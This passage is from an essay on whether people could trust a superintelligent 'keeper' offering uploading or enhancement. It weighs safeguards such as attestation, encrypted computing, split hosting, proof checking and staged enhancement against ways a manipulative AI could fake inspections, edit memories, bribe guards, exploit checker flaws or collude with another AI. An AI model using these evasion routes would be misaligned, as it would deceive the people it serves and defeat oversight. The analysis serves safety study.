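Because these powers are so useful to a manipulative keeper, an offer to upload people onto the keeper's own machines may be evidence that the keeper is manipulative. Suppose, for illustration, that a benevolent keeper would make this offer with probability 0.3, because it worries about the risks, and a manipulative one with probability 0.6. The offer then lowers the chance that the keeper is benevolent from 20% to 11%. An offer of only a memory drug might have raised that chance.

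### Why an upload can't trust its own inspection

A host can also edit an upload's memories and control everything it sees, which lets the host defeat any check the upload makes for itself. Suppose Ana spends a week inspecting the machine she runs on. She reads its designs, runs diagnostic programs, and calls her sister, who tells her that independent engineers have found nothing wrong. Ana would remember a clean inspection if the host were honest, but a dishonest host could produce the same memory by faking the diagnostics and her sister's voice, or by skipping the week and writing the memory directly. If Ana would be equally likely to have this memory in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the memory is no evidence of whether the host is honest.

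The sisters might agree on a password before the scan, but the host could find it in Ana's memory. If only her sister knows the password, Ana can't recognise it. Her sister is better placed than Ana to find out what is happening to Ana, which is one reason to keep some biological people as outside witnesses.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of a digital mind could observe the effects of a later change and then approve or veto it. This would help because a mind whose motives have been changed may want to keep the new ones. If someone makes Ana devoted to the keeper, she may not want her old attitude back, but a version of her saved before the change wouldn't share that devotion. However, the keeper could show the earlier Ana false effects, or restart her until she approved. The saved version would be a useful judge only if people stored and ran it on a machine the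 keeper couldn't reach.

Staying in a biological body would not fully protect people, because a superintelligence could also deceive them or drug their water. But it would have to act through their senses or their chemistry, which could leave traces, and it couldn't restore them to an earlier state and try again.

### Whether being run by someone else ends a person's agency

Nesov argues that people don't lose control of their decisions just because something else carries them out. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a host to the laws of physics. Physics carries out everything a person does, including every event in the brain that leads to a decision, but the person still decides, because their deciding is one of the things that physics carries out.

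Nesov's comparison of a person to a program leads to the same conclusion. If a host makes an adding program give 6 as the sum of 2 and 3, it has stopped running the program and put a 6 on the screen, but what the program computes hasn't changed. Similarly, as long as the host follows Ana's program, the resulting decisions are hers, even if they happen only inside a superintelligence's computer. If the host edits her, the resulting decision is no longer hers, and neither is any consent it obtains that way.

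This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an upload must be a puppet. Ana could be controlled by a host and still be free in Nesov's sense, as much the author of her decisions as she was in her body. But the argument gives no reason to expect that the host will leave her program alone. Nesov concedes that a superintelligence may ignore humans, just as a giant asteroid may strike in the physical world. Unlike physics, a host can also have aims, and it might alter a step because it dislikes where someone's thinking is heading.

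On Sparrow's view of freedom, the host would dominate Ana even if it never altered a step, because it could do so. Sparrow and Nesov can both be right, because Ana's decisions may be entirely her own even if she makes them only with the host's permission.

A host can also do a lot of harm without changing the program. It can run every step correctly and still pause Ana, copy her, lie to her about the outside world, or keep restoring her until she agrees. In the veto example, the Ana who finally agreed was really Ana. Nesov's test by possible lives would expose the trick, since she refuses in most of them, but the host may be the only one able to run it.

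### Computers that people build and guard

Sandberg proposed that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. He also mentioned encryption and tamper-resistant hardware. Chomanski objects that somebody has to enforce such protections, and that the enforcers would be as imperfect as the people the protections are meant to restrain. The objection is stronger under a keeper. If the keeper runs the courts and the police, Ana's legal ownership of her computer protects her only as long as the keeper chooses to enforce it.

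Physical possession of the hardware would give people more control than a legal title. People might be able to build machines large enough for a few ordinary minds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse neuron in simplified form takes between 300,000 and 4 million calculations a second. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between 26 and 344 quadrillion calculations a second, which is within reach of today's largest supercomputers. Memory and the links between processors are more serious obstacles, and simplified neurons may not be good enough. People could not house 10,000 minds enlarged almost to parity without the keeper's help.

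Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that rival powers might build to enforce a treaty. If the two sides build one together, the more skilled side might hide a Trojan horse that the other can't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it. Applied to uploads, this would mean that people design the computer and write the emulation software, while the keeper is free to point out mistakes. People would also need to make the chips without the keeper's factories, or use computers built before it took charge. This approach fails if people can't design anything capable enough.

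People would have to do the scanning too. Images of a human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. If the keeper produced that data, it could alter Ana's values before anyone switched her on, and nobody could find the change by reading the files. It could also keep a copy of her and experiment on it, even if people guarded the original.

They would then have to keep the machine secure. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the risks of emulation seem closely connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if people's property rights in computing time are enforceable, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. The paper considers conflicts among humans, and a superintelligence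 would be a much more capable attacker. The safest machine would therefore have no connection to any network, and guards would carry messages in and out on paper. Ana would be better protected but very isolated, and the keeper could still try to persuade or bribe the guards.

### A chip's signed report of what it is running

If people can't build the whole computer, they might rely on remote attestation, in which a chip reports what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and a matching fingerprint shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that program.

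For uploads, people could publish the emulation software and confirm that it contained no function for editing a mind or restoring an earlier version of it. A valid signature would then be evidence that the host was running this software rather than a copy with extra functions. Ana's sister should check the signature, since a dishonest host could show Ana a false message that it was valid.

The report can be trusted only if the key has stayed secret. If the keeper made the chip, it could have kept a copy of the key and could sign whatever it wanted. It might also extract the key from a chip that people had made. In 2018, security researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors, and could then forge reports. Intel issued fixes, but a superintelligence that had the chip could spend as long as it wanted looking for other weaknesses.

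Even a genuine report only identifies the program that the chip loaded. It doesn't show whether the pictures and sounds reaching Ana are real. The host could feed an old saved state of her mind to the approved software, unless the chip also kept a secure count of how often her state had changed. The host could also switch the chip off. And the report's signature would still be valid if a second copy of Ana were running on an ordinary computer elsewhere.

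### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption could stop a host from reading an upload's thoughts. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simplified example, Ana's sister hides the numbers 3 and 4 by adding two secret numbers, 58 and 71, and gives the host 61 and 75. The host adds them and returns 136. She subtracts 129, the sum of her secret numbers, and gets 7. The host has done the addition without learning the original numbers or the answer. Real systems can also multiply, but each multiplication adds random error, which the computer has to keep removing with a very slow procedure.

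The drawback of encrypted computing is that it is slow. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing on standard processors, and 100 to 10,000 times slower with custom chips. *FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar range, from 100 to 100,000 times. The table shows what this would mean for an upload that would run at normal human speed without encryption.

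| Slowdown (illustrative) | Time for one subjective day | Time for a ten-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 7 days |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 times | 274 years | 1.9 years |

If Ana's mind ran 10,000 times slower, she could go to sleep after her first day and wake to find her children had grown up. More hardware would help only up to a point, because processors can share the work within each moment of her thinking but must finish that moment before starting the next.

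Encrypted data also takes up 1,000 to 100,000 times as much space, according to Wang and colleagues. If a human neuron needs as much memory as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, a human mind would need about one to three million gigabytes unencrypted and at least a billion gigabytes encrypted. Wang and colleagues found that the best current systems spend 71% to 85% of their time moving data between storage and processors.

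A keeper might have computers that could run an unencrypted mind 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. These could run Ana's encrypted mind at about normal speed. But the keeper could do its own thinking on the same computers without encryption, which would give it 27 years of thought for each of her days. Unless the overhead of encryption falls dramatically, a fully encrypted upload would have privacy but almost no chance of thinking as fast as its keeper.

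Encryption also leaves the host with most of its other powers. The host can switch the machine off or restore an earlier encrypted state. In many systems anyone can encrypt new data, so the host could invent what Ana sees, even if it couldn't tell how she reacted. It could also change her encrypted data without reading it. People can demand a mathematical proof that the host did the right calculations, but producing the proof slows the computation. If the host did the original scan, it already has an unencrypted copy of Ana and can read that copy's thoughts.

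Someone outside must also hold the key, to encrypt what Ana sees and decrypt what she says. That person could read her mind, so she would depend less on the host but would depend on the keyholder too.

A benevolent keeper might have a decent reason to refuse encryption. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to inspect any hardware that could house digital minds, because someone could otherwise secretly create, imprison and abuse minds inside it. They suggest sending in a digital inspector, perhaps with published code, that reports whether a crime is taking place and then forgets everything else it saw. A keeper that refused encryption but accepted such inspectors would be easier to trust than one that refused both. People would have to write the inspector themselves and run it on their own machine, since the keeper could otherwise do anything to the inspector that it could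 do to Ana.

### Dividing a mind between rival hosts

People could also divide each upload among several hosts so that none of them had the whole mind. For example, Ana's sister could share the number 7 among three hosts by giving them 52, 31 and 24, which add up to 107. The last two digits, 07, give the hidden number. Any two hosts could compare their numbers and still learn nothing about the third host's number or the hidden one. The hosts can add two hidden numbers by each adding their own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

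Even at the speed of light, those messages would take about 3.3 milliseconds to travel between hosts 1,000 kilometres apart. If the emulation moves forward a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and the hosts have to exchange at least one message at each step, Ana would run at least 33 times slower than a biological brain, however fast the computers were. Hosts 30 kilometres apart could avoid this delay, but a single power could more easily control them all.

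Dividing the mind protects it only if the hosts are real rivals. If each of three hosts had an independent 10% chance of being willing to pool its data with the others, the chance that all three would pool their data is one in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the keeper secretly controls all three, the total risk is a little over 5%, and adding a fourth or fifth host would hardly reduce it. A dominant keeper has no rivals, so this protection requires other AIs or human governments with computers that the keeper can't take over. Unless the system can work with some pieces missing, any one host can still stop Ana by refusing to take part.

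Chomanski prefers a simpler form of rivalry, in which an upload can leave a host that treats it badly. He adapts an account of vulnerability on which someone is extremely vulnerable if they need something that only one party can provide and that party is free to withhold it. They are less vulnerable if several independent parties can provide it. Uploads that earned money could pay companies or states to protect them, which would give those providers a selfish reason to treat them well. People could sign contracts for this protection before they were scanned.

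This arrangement is meant for a world of competing and mostly self-interested humans, so it would be little use if the keeper controlled the market. Leaving also doesn't remove the old host's power, because nobody can prove that the host has deleted every copy. If it kept one, that copy of Ana would remember deciding to leave, and the host could show her a convincing new home.

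## Terms that would make the offer hard to fake

People can ask for terms that a manipulative keeper could not honor without defeating its own aims, rather than simply accepting or refusing the offer. No source lists such terms, so the table draws seven from the tests and safeguards discussed so far.

| Term | Deception it should prevent | How a manipulative keeper might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper publishes every design | Hidden functions in a drug, implant or program | Publish a design whose harmful effects nobody can foresee |
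| People build and install the devices | Devices that differ from the published design | Supply the machine tools, or bribe the builders |
| People receive computers, factories and energy before any treatment starts | A promise of independence that the keeper later breaks | Keep a hidden way to switch everything off |
| A lottery picks the volunteers | A first group of unusually trusting people | Influence who applies |
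| Anyone may refuse or stop without penalty | Consent that people give out of fear | Make refusers' lives slightly worse in ways that are hard to trace |
| Some people stay unenhanced | The loss of every witness with an unaltered mind | Persuade them to join, or keep them too ignorant to object |
| The keeper teaches the science, and people design the enhancement | Tampering built into the keeper's own designs | Leave important facts out of the lessons |

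Published designs are useful only if the devices match them. Suppose the keeper delivers 10,300 implants and has secretly altered 1% of them. If testers take apart 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered implant. If the keeper has altered only five, which it intends for likely leaders, the chance falls to 14%. But if testers assign the remaining implants to volunteers at random after the inspection, the keeper can't choose who gets the altered ones. To be fairly sure of reaching the leaders, it would have to alter a large share of the batch, which the inspection would almost certainly catch.

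If people build the implants themselves, the keeper has no chance to swap them, but human factories may be unable to make anything so advanced. People could then ask for a cruder version that they can make. A benevolent keeper might reasonably regret that this version would do less for the volunteers, but would have little reason to refuse.

The third term, independence from the keeper, probably provides the best evidence, because it is the one a manipulative keeper would be most reluctant to grant. The keeper should hand over the power stations before treating people, because treated people may no longer want to use them against it. People should also run the stations and computers without the keeper for some months before treatment starts, although they might not discover a hidden off switch until the keeper used it. They should keep any veto they still have until the programme is over.

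Without a lottery, the keeper could get favourable results by choosing volunteers who already trust it. If 100,000 people apply and 20% of them trust the keeper completely, it can fill all 10,000 places with these believers, and every one of them will speak well of it afterwards. A lottery would give believers about 2,000 places. A lottery conflicts somewhat with Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to enhance people who are already visibly altruistic, since a random volunteer might misuse great powers. People could set the entry requirements themselves and hold the lottery among those who pass.

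The freedom to refuse has to extend beyond the moment of consent. A keeper that runs the farms and hospitals could let refusers wait a little longer for surgery, and nobody would be able to prove why. People could compare waiting times for refusers and volunteers, using records that human clerks keep. Some pressure would arise even under a benevolent keeper, because unenhanced people might find it hard to compete for jobs. This term should therefore probably include a guaranteed income for them.

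If the unenhanced group consists only of refusers, it will be full of people who distrusted the keeper from the start, and the keeper can dismiss their objections as prejudice. Some members should therefore be applicants who lost the lottery and agreed to wait. The group also needs its own schools and newspapers, and a real power such as the right to halt the programme. Its members may still fail to understand much of what they are judging.

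### Teaching the science instead of supplying the treatment

The last term follows Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should gain dangerous powers through their own work. The keeper would teach neuroscience until human researchers could design a memory drug or an implant, then leave the design work to them.

A keeper that teaches researchers the science gives up more than one that supplies a finished product. A keeper can withdraw an implant or stop updating it, but it can't easily take back knowledge that thousands of people have learned and tested. The researchers would also be better at recognising a suspicious design if the keeper later offered one. False lessons are risky for the keeper because people can check them by experiment. If a textbook gives the wrong account of how a brain chemical affects memory, drugs based on it should fail in mice.

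Omissions are much harder to catch. The keeper could teach only true facts but leave out that a certain kind of drug makes people more trusting. Researchers might then unknowingly build the tampering into their own design. They could reduce this risk by choosing their own experiments, especially on subjects the keeper seems uninterested in, but nobody can list everything a superintelligence knows and hasn't mentioned.

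This route would also be slow, perhaps taking several generations, and people would die waiting for treatments the keeper could have supplied in a year. Human teams are also more likely than the keeper to damage a brain by accident. So a benevolent keeper might dislike this term for good reasons, or agree to teach how memory works but not how to trigger intense pleasure.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

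All these terms assume that people can check at least some of the work of a mind far beyond their own. A simple example gives some reason to think they can. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He shows her one, puts both behind his back, brings one out again, and asks whether it is the same ball. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So after 20 right answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

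He also needs to keep his hands hidden. If there is a mirror behind him, his friend can answer correctly whatever colour the balls are. A keeper that can watch the testers can pass their test in the same way.

Computer scientists call such a procedure an interactive proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe the general form in *How to Avoid Debate*. A powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a much weaker verifier, which should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones.

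*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit how often a prover could get a false claim accepted, whatever its strategy, from weaker ones that limit only the average error over a range of tasks. People under a keeper would need the stronger kind, because a manipulative keeper would look for the cases in which the verifier does worst. They would also need to allow for their own mistakes, since much of the earlier work assumes that the checker makes none.

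Mathematics is the largest real example of people checking work they could not have done. In a system called Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof as computer code, and a program called the kernel mechanically checks that each step follows from the rules, however hard the proof was to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its AI, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

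Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take five months. The Xena post describes an attempt to examine the proof at Anthropic's request. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a loan is harmless between colleagues, but people under a superintelligence's control could not accept one, because whoever controls the computer can make it report success.

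They would also be trusting the checking program. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman thinks that someone who wants to know that a theorem is true has to study the proof and become convinced of it.

Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, is usually reliable, but a cheat could exploit flaws that an honest mathematician would never run into. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, on 25 July 2026. The proof, which Kumar produced with help from AI, exploited a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers received a report three days after the proof appeared and released a fix an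 hour later. Lean (2026) warns in its release notes that a malicious program could have used the flaw to get any theorem accepted.

Independent checkers help, though less than one might hope. The checker nanoda did not have Lean's flaw, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit that flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's developers also describe another flaw, for which a bogus proof got past both programs. They believe a third checker would have rejected it. These flaws are no reason to doubt the year's new theorems, but a superintelligence could deliberately look for more. People would want several checkers, written by different teams and as simple as possible.

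### What nobody can state exactly

Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it receives, which may not be the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that states this for natural numbers. The code looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

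Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could have wrongly assumed that the main theorem had been checked. A keeper could cause such misunderstandings deliberately.

Long definitions make this harder to notice. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and the Xena post's writer has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a botched version would probably be false. People couldn't rely on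 this kind of evidence when checking an enhancement, because many inadequate statements about a person's values, such as that the volunteer still loves their children, would be true and easy to prove.

Nobody has stated exactly what it means for an enhancement to leave a person's values intact. People could require a volunteer to give the same answers to 1,000 questions before and after treatment, but this would allow tampering with anything the questions missed and forbid the volunteer from honestly changing their mind. People could instead forbid any change outside the parts of the brain that store memories, but what people remember affects what they care about. Christman's condition is that the person would have accepted the process if they had reflected on it properly. This is closer to what people mean, but nobody knows how to write "properly" as code.

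People could still demand proofs of narrower claims, such as that an implant's software never sends data while a certain switch is off, or never delivers more than a certain current. These proofs would rule out particular kinds of tampering, but only if the hardware works as described.

People have to judge the rest themselves. The classical results about interactive proofs apply to claims with an exact mathematical definition, and they don't automatically carry over to claims that depend on many questions only a person can settle. Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can still check such a claim by having people answer only a few of those questions, provided the claim is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion.

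Suppose the keeper's argument that an implant is safe depends on 10,000 small human judgements, such as whether a volunteer would have welcomed some change in advance. If the conclusion would be wrong only when at least 5% of the reported judgements were false, people who rechecked 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance of finding a false one. If a single false judgement could make the conclusion wrong, the same effort would have only a 1% chance of finding it. One hidden detail might well be enough to cause a blind spot or a small increase in trust. People could therefore insist on enhancements whose safety doesn't depend on any single part or judgement, though they would have to check that this was true.

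A second AI could look for the hidden detail by debating the first, with a person deciding who is right. But Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally able AIs, at least one of them truthful, and people under a single keeper may have no second AI. A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other only estimates how likely each is to be true. To win, the first AI has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, so if neither can find a flaw, the claim fails.

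People could treat the keeper's arguments similarly. If an argument needs 100 separate claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 37%, assuming they are independent. People should then reject the argument even if they can't say which claim is false. Some correct arguments will fail too, a drawback that Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept for their own method. A benevolent keeper might have to give up a good enhancement because it could not find a more robust argument for it.

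### Enhancement in stages

People might be able to judge a small improvement even if they could never judge a huge one. Unenhanced people could assess the first volunteers, those volunteers could assess slightly cleverer ones, and so on until the enhanced people matched the superintelligence.

*A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a formal system that works this way. It has 11 proof checkers, each more capable than the one before. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps and is simple enough that people can confirm it is sound by ordinary discussion. Level 1 then checks a proof that Level 2 never accepts anything Level 1 could not have proved, Level 2 checks a similar proof about Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Level 11 helps find these proofs, but nobody has to trust it while it does so. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11.

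Human stages could divide the work in the same way, with the cleverest volunteers writing the case for the next stage and less enhanced people checking it. But each proof checker has to meet an exact standard, and people have no such standard for values. People would also make some mistakes at each stage, and these would accumulate. If each step carries a 1% chance of undetected tampering, the chance of at least one case in 30 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

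| Chance of undetected tampering per step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep the total risk below 5% over 30 steps, people would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.17%. Smaller steps help only if they are much easier to check. With 60 steps instead of 30, the total would stay at 26% if the risk per step fell by half, to 0.5%, but drop to 16% if the risk per step fell to 0.3%.

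The calculation treats every step as equally safe, but a manipulative keeper only has to succeed once and could wait for the weakest step. The volunteers it had altered would then judge the next stage, so later checks would be unlikely to correct the damage.

Values could also drift by amounts too small to detect at any single stage. If each of 30 treatments raises trust in the keeper by 0.03 standard deviations, judges could mistake one such increase for chance even in a trial with 5,000 people in each group. Together the treatments would raise trust by 0.9 standard deviations, a very large change. Judges should therefore compare volunteers at every stage with the sealed statements they wrote before the first stage, as well as with their results from the previous stage.

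The worst difficulty with stages is that the most enhanced people are the best judges of the keeper but also the most likely to have been altered by it. Suppose unenhanced people would notice 10% of the keeper's harmful plans, and the most enhanced would notice 90% unless the keeper had tampered with them. If there is a 26% chance of tampering, and tampering would make them approve everything, they would still notice 67% on average, so it would be foolish to ignore them. But if they all have the same implant, the keeper has probably altered all of them or none, so a unanimous vote from 10,000 of them is worth little more than one person's opinion.

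People can partly escape the circle by treating objections and approvals differently. Someone who finds a flaw can usually point to it, and confirming that flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. An enhanced volunteer might need a year to discover that a clause on page 4,000 lets the keeper cancel elections, but an unenhanced lawyer could then confirm it in an afternoon. So enhanced people should be able to stop the keeper's plans, but their approval should never be enough without the consent of people at earlier stages. This requires some people to remain at each stage. The arrangement fails for flaws that only enhanced people can understand, and those are likely to become more common near parity.

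### What acceptance would add to the odds

By Bayes' rule, a keeper's acceptance of strict terms can be far stronger evidence of benevolence than a bare offer. Suppose a benevolent keeper would accept the terms 40% of the time and a manipulative one 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 keepers are benevolent and 80 are manipulative, we would expect 8 benevolent keepers and 0.8 manipulative ones to accept. Acceptance therefore raises the probability that a keeper is benevolent from 20% to about 91%. These figures, like the others in this part of the argument, are illustrative.

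Refusal lowers the probability that the keeper is benevolent only to 13%, because the figures are based on the assumption that most benevolent keepers would refuse too. They might think the terms are too slow, or worry about giving unenhanced humans their own factories and computers. A keeper that accepts five terms and explains its objections to the other two is harder to assess, but people can at least ask whether it rejected the ones that would hinder a manipulative keeper most.

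The 0.01 must be the probability that a manipulative keeper actually carries out the terms. Such a keeper loses nothing by merely agreeing to them, and might do that with probability 0.3. People who have heard only a promise should therefore raise their estimate from 20% to 25%, and raise it to 91% only once they control the power stations.

The terms do much less to identify a mistaken keeper. If the starting beliefs are 20% benevolent, 20% mistaken and 60% manipulative, and a mistaken keeper accepts as often as a benevolent one, acceptance makes it 96% likely that the keeper is sincere but only 48% likely that it is benevolent. Several terms would still limit the harm. For example, if the first volunteers lose the ability to grieve, the unenhanced group can notice and halt the programme.

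### When the odds are good enough

Whether 91% is enough depends on what people could lose. Let p be the probability that the keeper is benevolent. Accepting is better than refusing, on average, when:

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which is the same as:

p > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The gain and the loss are both relative to what would happen if people refused. If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, p must exceed 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 99%.

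The threshold should therefore differ from stage to stage. For a memory drug that volunteers can stop taking, the loss might be about equal to the gain, so a probability just over 50% would be enough. Uploading might need 99%. Someone who was 91% confident could sensibly take the drug, hesitate over a permanent implant and refuse uploading. The stakes also depend on what people still control. If accepting means giving up the last human veto, a wrong decision could destroy everyone's future, including that of people who never volunteered.

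The rule compares accepting now with refusing for good, but people can often wait. If another five years of testing would probably settle the matter, waiting may be better than accepting even when p is above the threshold. Waiting has its own risks, though, and a volunteer with a fatal disease might reasonably accept much worse odds. People who think the keeper could be mistaken should also use the probability that the result will be good, not that the keeper means well.

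In the example, a small error in the 0.01 probability that a manipulative keeper would carry out the terms would change the decision. The chance that the keeper is benevolent falls below 90% if that probability is above about 0.011, and is 83% if it is 0.02.

### Whether a superintelligence could corrupt every check

The strongest objection to these terms is that nobody has justified a figure as low as 0.01. A superintelligence could persuade, bribe or drug the human testers. It could also alter their instruments, or give them a design that passes every test but causes harm in a way nobody has thought of. A manipulative keeper would then give up very little by carrying out the terms.

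Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, supports most of this objection. He argues that people can't tell whether a superintelligence's output will have good consequences by inspecting it, because the output takes effect in a world they only partly understand. In his view, if people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in the plan's field. He also thinks that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, people can't check beforehand that it is safe.

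Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study its complete design and still not understand why cold air came out, because it relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. He thinks the human mind is an especially bad area in which to face a superintelligence, because people understand it so poorly and already know of oddities such as optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. If he is right, publishing the designs and using human builders would do little to protect volunteers, because the builders might follow a design exactly and still not foresee its effects.

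He warns that when developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Something similar could happen if the keeper may submit new designs until one passes. If each harmful design has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The terms should therefore limit resubmissions and count each failure against the keeper. He also doubts that people could use one superintelligence to check another, because the two could make a deal that left humans out. The designer could, for example, promise the checker half the universe for approving its work.

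Even a small chance that the keeper can corrupt everything makes its acceptance of the terms much weaker evidence of benevolence. For example, a manipulative keeper might accept with probability 0.4 if it has this ability, the same as a benevolent keeper, but with probability 0.01 if it doesn't.

| Chance that a manipulative keeper can corrupt every check (illustrative) | Chance that a manipulative keeper accepts | Belief that the keeper is benevolent after acceptance |
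|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.049 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.205 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 20% |

Even a 1% chance makes the 90% threshold unreachable. For a superintelligence that has run the world for decades, 50% might be too low.

There are two partial replies. First, Yudkowsky's argument is about plans whose effects people can't predict, and some of the terms require little prediction. People can know whether they are free to refuse an implant without understanding how it works, and they can know whether human guards control a power station, though the keeper could still manipulate the guards. Second, a keeper that could corrupt every tester and instrument might be too dominant to need people's trust. But the most dangerous keeper may be one that can manipulate almost anyone and has strong reason to, because it can't yet seize the last few data centres by force.

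The best available option is to set up the checks before the AI becomes dominant. People could write simple proof checkers and print the code, store computers and brain scanners, and record how well ordinary people do on difficult tests. They could also agree on the terms in advance, so that the AI has no part in choosing them, and keep physical control of something it would need. Starting early gives people time to find flaws in the checks, as they did with Lean, while nothing much cleverer than they are is trying to hide those flaws. They should make many copies of the code, records and terms and give them to independent groups.

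These preparations would make the keeper's acceptance stronger evidence, but not conclusive. If they reduced the chance that the keeper could corrupt every check from 50% to 5%, its acceptance would raise someone's belief to 77% instead of 33%. That might justify a reversible treatment but not uploading. The keeper could still find a weakness in an old checker or win over the people guarding it. It might also have influenced the preparations when it was weaker, particularly if its developers had let it write the software.

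If nobody prepared anything, people have very little evidence to judge by. A result that reflects badly on the keeper would still be informative, but a favourable one would leave them at roughly the 20% they started from. At 20%, the rule allows them to accept only if the possible gain is more than four times the possible loss. A mild drug might meet this condition if they can make it themselves and can stop taking it, but a scan that destroys the brain would not.
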